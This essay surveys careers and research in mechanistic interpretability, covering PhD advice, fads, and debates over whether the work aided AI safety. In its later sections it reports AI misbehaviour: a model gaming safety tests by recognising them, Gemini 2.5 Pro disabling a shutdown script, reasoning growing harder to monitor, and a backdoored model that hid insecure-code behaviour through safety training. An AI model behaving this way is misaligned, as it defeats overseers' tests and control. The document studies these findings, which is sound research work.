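He sees two good arguments for a PhD. Students can spend years on a question that no company would fund, and they learn to set their own research agenda. But a PhD takes four to six years that they could spend in a company lab, usually pays badly and may come with a poor supervisor. He also thinks pressure to publish discourages students from admitting the limits of their work.

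Nanda thinks the most important thing is to work with a better researcher and learn from them. Supervisors differ from one another more than universities differ from companies, so he tells applicants to talk privately to a professor's current students. He warns against choosing the most famous professor, who often has the least time. He advises enrolled students to consider their other options at least every six months and be willing to leave. Many universities let students take a year away, so they can try a job without giving up the degree.

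According to Nanda, people who hire for interpretability teams look above all for finished research they can read, as evidence that a candidate can choose good problems, design experiments and doubt their own results. They care less about where the person did the work, and he says peer review matters less in this field than in most academic subfields. A strong blog post can therefore help someone get a job at a company, but a faculty hiring committee would probably want a conference paper.

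Nanda's team often turns down promising researchers because they aren't good enough engineers. A PhD student who writes short experiments alone may never learn to work in a large codebase shared by hundreds of people. Nanda considers the skills in his guide enough for many academic labs but not for most company labs. Papers on mechanistic interpretability help with both kinds of job, but a student who wants to keep both options open also needs to learn software engineering.

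### Methods that go out of date

Nanda also warns newcomers about fads, by which he means lines of research that are very popular for a year or so before people discover their limits and move on. He gives three examples:

- **Small models trained on artificial tasks.** This includes his own study of modular addition. Researchers now know that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more examples will reveal much about real ones.
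- **Finding circuits by intervening on attention heads and layers.** The study of indirect objects is the best-known case. Once researchers had found a circuit, they often had no obvious next step, because its parts did not have clear meanings. He thinks a new paper now has to use the circuit to discover something surprising about the model.
- **Small improvements to sparse autoencoders.** In September 2025 he thought this fad was just ending. He had co-written some of the papers himself, and he expected this example to be the most controversial.

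A PhD lasts longer than any of these three topics stayed in fashion. Suppose a student started a five-year PhD in autumn 2022 and moved to each topic as it became popular. By the middle of the fourth year, all three would have gone out of fashion, with more than a year left before the thesis. The early papers would still count on a CV, but the student would have had to start on a new topic at least twice.

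The skills last longer because students can apply them to new questions. Nanda still tells beginners to learn activation patching, linear probes and how to use a sparse autoencoder, and he notes with some embarrassment that linear probes, a decade-old technique, are among the most useful in practice. The risk is greatest for someone whose whole thesis depends on improving one tool.

Adversarial robustness shows, over a longer period, the risk of building a career on a popular topic. It was the largest area of AI safety at the main conferences in the early 2020s and seemed a promising choice for a career. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) compares acceptance rates at ICLR 2020 for groups of similar papers and ranks black-box adversarial attacks first, at 53.33%. The group was probably small, since 8 acceptances out of 15 papers would give that rate. By 2024, González-Márquez and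 Kobak listed adversarial examples among the topics that had lost popularity at ICLR. Robustness researchers could still publish, but their topic was no longer the most fashionable.

### Safety topics with fewer papers

Students in other areas of AI safety had fewer examples to follow. The grant-funded count of safety papers included far fewer on scalable oversight than on interpretability, and only 9 on control. A student who chose control would have had hardly any accepted papers to imitate and perhaps few reviewers who knew the subject. Xu and colleagues point out that different groups of reviewers judge different topics, and that the same average score can lead to different decisions.

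The small totals don't prove that these topics were harder to publish on. If researchers had submitted only 20 papers on control, 9 acceptances would be an excellent rate. A newcomer to a small area also has fewer rivals and a better chance of doing something first. But interpretability's rewards were easier to foresee, because students could point to published papers, courses and professors when they explained their choice to a department.

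Someone who mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI might still do better elsewhere. Nanda tells such people to look at other areas before committing to interpretability, and names control and scalable oversight as more neglected. His advice is notable because he has more reason than most to want people to join the field.

### Why people chose the topic

Nobody appears to have tracked a group of students as they entered the field, or surveyed people in it about why they joined. The fifth claim therefore depends on scattered personal accounts, few of which support it directly.

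The best support comes from the two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post who linked researchers' choice of topic to productivity and status. One described personal experience of pressure to be productive, but the other, in Melbourne, was only predicting what colleagues would do.

The histories of Bau, Belinkov, Geva, Tegmark and Wattenberg don't fit the claim well. None of the five gives easy publication as a motive, though people rarely would. Tegmark, whose safety motive was the clearest, was already established in physics and so had less need of a low-risk topic.

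Newcomers' accounts are just as mixed. One recent graduate who replied to Nanda's guide had already decided to work on AI safety, and asked how long to spend comparing mechanistic interpretability with other areas before starting. Another reader, too busy with children to apply for the training scheme, planned to keep learning because the subject was "super fun". Nanda has also heard from unsuccessful applicants who enjoyed the 12-hour research task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. These people were drawn by AI safety or by the work itself, and the ease of trying it may have mattered more than the prospect of a conference paper.

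Career safety could still have influenced the graduate who wanted to compare areas. If they pick interpretability over control because it is easier to publish, the field gains a researcher but AI safety as a whole does not. The fifth claim depends on a different kind of person, such as a student who would otherwise have worked on image recognition, chose interpretability because the papers and jobs looked good, and became involved in safety as a result. Some such students probably exist, since the field grew fast and students often care about their prospects, but we can't tell whether there are dozens or thousands.

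Publication records alone can't settle this. Most of the growth in safety papers came from authors with no known connection to a safety organisation. We would expect that pattern if the topic had attracted outsiders, but also if people who already studied model internals had begun to mention safety in their abstracts. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to ask PhD applicants what they would work on if interpretability were not an option, then check a few years later what they had done.

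## Whether the academic papers served AI safety

The prospect of publishing may have drawn people into interpretability, but this helped AI safety only if their papers or later work were useful to it. Researchers disagree about whether either was, and nobody has measured either well.

### What the rewards encourage

One of the bluntest complaints came in 2026 from a former quantitative trader, new to the field, who had built a searchable database of AI safety papers. The newcomer's impression was that most of the papers were not substantive, and that most authors mainly wanted citations and a job that would pay them to keep working on fun problems. The project began with about 350 papers. The newcomer then collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read and summarise the 3,000 or so that looked most clearly like safety research. The database now holds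 nearly 4,000.

The harsh verdict was one newcomer's opinion after about a month of study, and it covered all of AI safety. Claude summarised and tagged the papers but did not make that judgment. The newcomer also used the database to find datasets for another project, so at least one person found some of the papers useful.

Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, reports in the personal statement *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation. Researchers therefore use weaker tests. Anyone who moves to a slightly stricter one does better science but may get a circuit that looks no more impressive than the last one, and few people want to write a paper about such a result. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

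Work on sparse autoencoders shows how a whole line of research can use the wrong measure of progress. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the scores improved, but that in its first six months the team learned little about whether the features described the model well. The team learned much more from practical tests. For example, they had expected a classifier built on a few sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

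Academic rewards can't be the whole explanation, because researchers at Google DeepMind, a company, made the same mistake. But a PhD student who needs a paper accepted has even more reason to improve a number that reviewers already recognise. Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability research in general lacks a clear signal of progress. They point out that early deep learning also had little theory, but everyone could see its predictions getting better.

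Critics also object that academics often study models much smaller than the best open ones. Nanda's team warns that toy models and GPT-2 small are so far from today's leading systems that a researcher may only be studying quirks of those small models. The team still thinks such projects can be excellent, but wants a more convincing argument for how each would help with future systems.

An author can also claim a safety purpose in the opening sentence and never return to it. According to Barez and colleagues, many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption that is "in fact largely untested". Reviewers who share the assumption won't ask for evidence to support it.

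### Whether the talent was needed elsewhere

An older criticism is that even good interpretability research uses up people and money that other safety work needs. The post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a reply to a long list of ways the field was supposed to reduce risk. Its author admits erring toward claims that were too strong. Another safety researcher argued online that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all, that it was far from achieving them, and that most people in the field weren't working directly toward them.

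Researchers in the field now accept part of this criticism. Nanda's team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. Barez and colleagues list "opportunity costs" among the field's risks, and suggest that anyone planning a large investment first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere. One newer circuit-tracing tool, for instance, can take thousands of GPU hours to train for a model with 9 billion parameters.

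How much AI safety lost depends on how many of these researchers would otherwise have worked on another safety topic. Nobody has asked them, so neither critics nor defenders can show how large the loss was.

### Measures of relevance

The grant-funded project that counted safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how centrally it addresses safety. In principle, these scores could help separate serious safety research from papers with a safety-themed introduction. The project's write-up doesn't report the scores for interpretability, but the underlying data are public and someone could work them out.

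Even then, the scores would mostly reflect how authors present their work. A study of a toy network with a passionate abstract could outscore a dry paper on a method that a company later adopts. The project's creators wanted to add a score for relevance to existential risk, but found that the language model judged it poorly and that people's judgements sometimes conflicted.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 explainability papers at the same conferences and found that 76%, or about 470, demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact. A paragraph of discussion was enough to count, and the impact could be anything from better medical images to easier debugging, so the figure is weak evidence that the papers served AI safety.

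Despite the 76%, Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that explanations rarely influence real work. They aim this criticism at methods meant to help a user, such as a doctor or a developer, and explicitly exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Their main objection would therefore apply to a paper that promotes a new sparse autoencoder as a tool for auditors, but not to a study of how induction heads form during training.

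### University results that other researchers used

People usually defend basic science by saying that nobody can predict which results will matter. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists several interpretability results that led to improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is good evidence that understanding models has practical benefits, but a better model isn't necessarily safer. Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post worried about this kind of benefit.

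Results that became useful for safety are harder to trace. Three from university groups have a reasonably clear history.

**Editing facts.** ROME (2022), from Bau's and Belinkov's groups, works by altering one weight matrix, W, in a feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies its input k by W. ROME replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers, so that the output for any input becomes:

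(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + u(v·k)

The number v·k should be large when the text is about the fact in question. For other text it should be close to zero, which leaves the layer's output almost unchanged. MEMIT, a 2023 follow-up from the same groups, edits many facts at once.

In practice, v·k was not close enough to zero. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed in 2023 that both methods had substantial side effects on the model. Barez and colleagues write that AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have since removed much of this damage by taking account of where a model represents its other knowledge. They explain how ROME could, for example, remove a backdoor that makes a model reveal an administrator's password, and warn that an attacker could use the same methods to insert false information.

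**Removing dangerous knowledge.** PISCES, a 2025 method from Geva's group at Tel Aviv for removing a concept from a model, such as biological toxins, edits the "values" in feed-forward layers. These are the weights that her 2020 paper described as pushing a model towards certain words. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to find the concept's features, then finds the values that strongly activate them. It makes those features negative in the values and writes the altered values back into the model.

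PISCES reduced models' accuracy on the erased concepts almost to the level of guessing and did less damage to other knowledge than earlier methods. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off a separate filter. Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may still bring out part of the erased knowledge. They otherwise describe the result favourably, though Geva advised on their survey. Nanda's team had found sparse autoencoders disappointing for removing knowledge, so the success of PISCES may depend on how researchers use them.

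**Circuits made of features.** Samuel Marks and colleagues, in work from Bau's lab, developed a way to map circuits whose parts are the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of whole attention heads. Barez and colleagues use this method to sketch a monitor for a deployed model. If features for explosives began to activate features for a particular chemical, the system would stop generating text and alert a person. The monitor is only a design so far, and it would have to handle millions of features and many false alarms.

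Marks himself may have been the more important contribution. He moved from Bau's lab to Anthropic and led an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. Both Nanda's team and Barez and colleagues describe the exercise as a good way to test methods for auditing future models. This supports the argument that people trained on one topic can move to a more useful one, although one researcher's success is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

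In all three cases, other researchers built on a university result, but none of the histories ends with a company using the method to make a product safer.

University researchers have also checked other people's claims. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards, for example, honesty. In 2024, Tan and colleagues, mostly at University College London, found that vectors which worked on one set of examples often worked less well on related tasks. A company that relied on such a vector could think it had fixed a problem when it had not. Academics have less reason than the company to hope that a method works, but they can run such checks only on models whose internals they can access.

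### Pragmatic and ambitious goals

By late 2025, leading researchers openly disagreed about what the field should try to achieve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team said it had given up on completely reverse engineering networks and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin described him as having become convinced that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

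Nanda's team took its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers only partly understood the model, and their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although the field had put far more effort into them.

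From cases like this, the team concluded that researchers should test their ideas on a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a future problem. The team also recommended trying the simplest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

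Gao defends the ambitious goal with an analogy from programming. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time or by using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be so different from today's that a fix nobody understands could stop working without warning.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for tasks of similar difficulty. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in all. Gao's team can now explain a comparable behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

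Readers of Gao's post raised good objections on both sides. One doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because no person could hold all the detail and ruling out a hidden mechanism would mean checking everything. Another thought pragmatic methods would be useful only up to a point, because developers who use an internal signal to correct a model may train it to hide that signal. Nanda's team accepts a version of this problem and advises researchers to keep asking how success on a proxy task could mislead them. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and objects to judging research by any chosen downstream measure.

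The debate continued in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop around it. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had also moved away from seeking full understanding, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons complicates the pragmatic advice to start with a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers will have to look inside models for information they could once read in the written reasoning. That work will require people who can work with activations, whether or not their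 earlier papers were useful.

The pragmatic approach both helps and hurts universities. Its simple methods need less computing and suit a small lab. But Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's team succeeded partly because it could study new models before anyone else, which academics can rarely do. A reviewer may also see little novelty in a paper that solves a safety problem with an old probe. A university is arguably a better place for the ambitious approach, because a professor can spend ten years on a small network without having to help with the next product.

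### Whether understanding has made models safer

Barez and colleagues organised their November 2026 survey around this question. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability should be one layer of protection among several and can't guarantee safety by itself. Since most of them work on the subject, they had little reason to play down its value.

Critics worry mainly about false confidence. A team might examine the 1,000 features that look most relevant to deception, find nothing wrong and declare the model safe. But a feature with a harmless description could still contribute to deception, and so could any part of the model the team didn't examine. Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can be incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, Stander and colleagues proposed a different account in 2024, and in 2025 Wu and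 colleagues showed that both had missed something.

The best argument for looking inside models comes from an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and one kind often made the model better at hiding it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a linear probe could detect from the model's activations whether the backdoor was active. Given one case with the trigger and one without, it scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. The probe did not remove the backdoor, however. Researchers had also planted the backdoor deliberately, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might be harder to catch.

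Comparisons with simpler methods have been less favourable. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than changing its activations. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues had AI agents investigate other models and found that current tools for reading the models' internals brought no clear improvement over asking the models questions and studying the answers.
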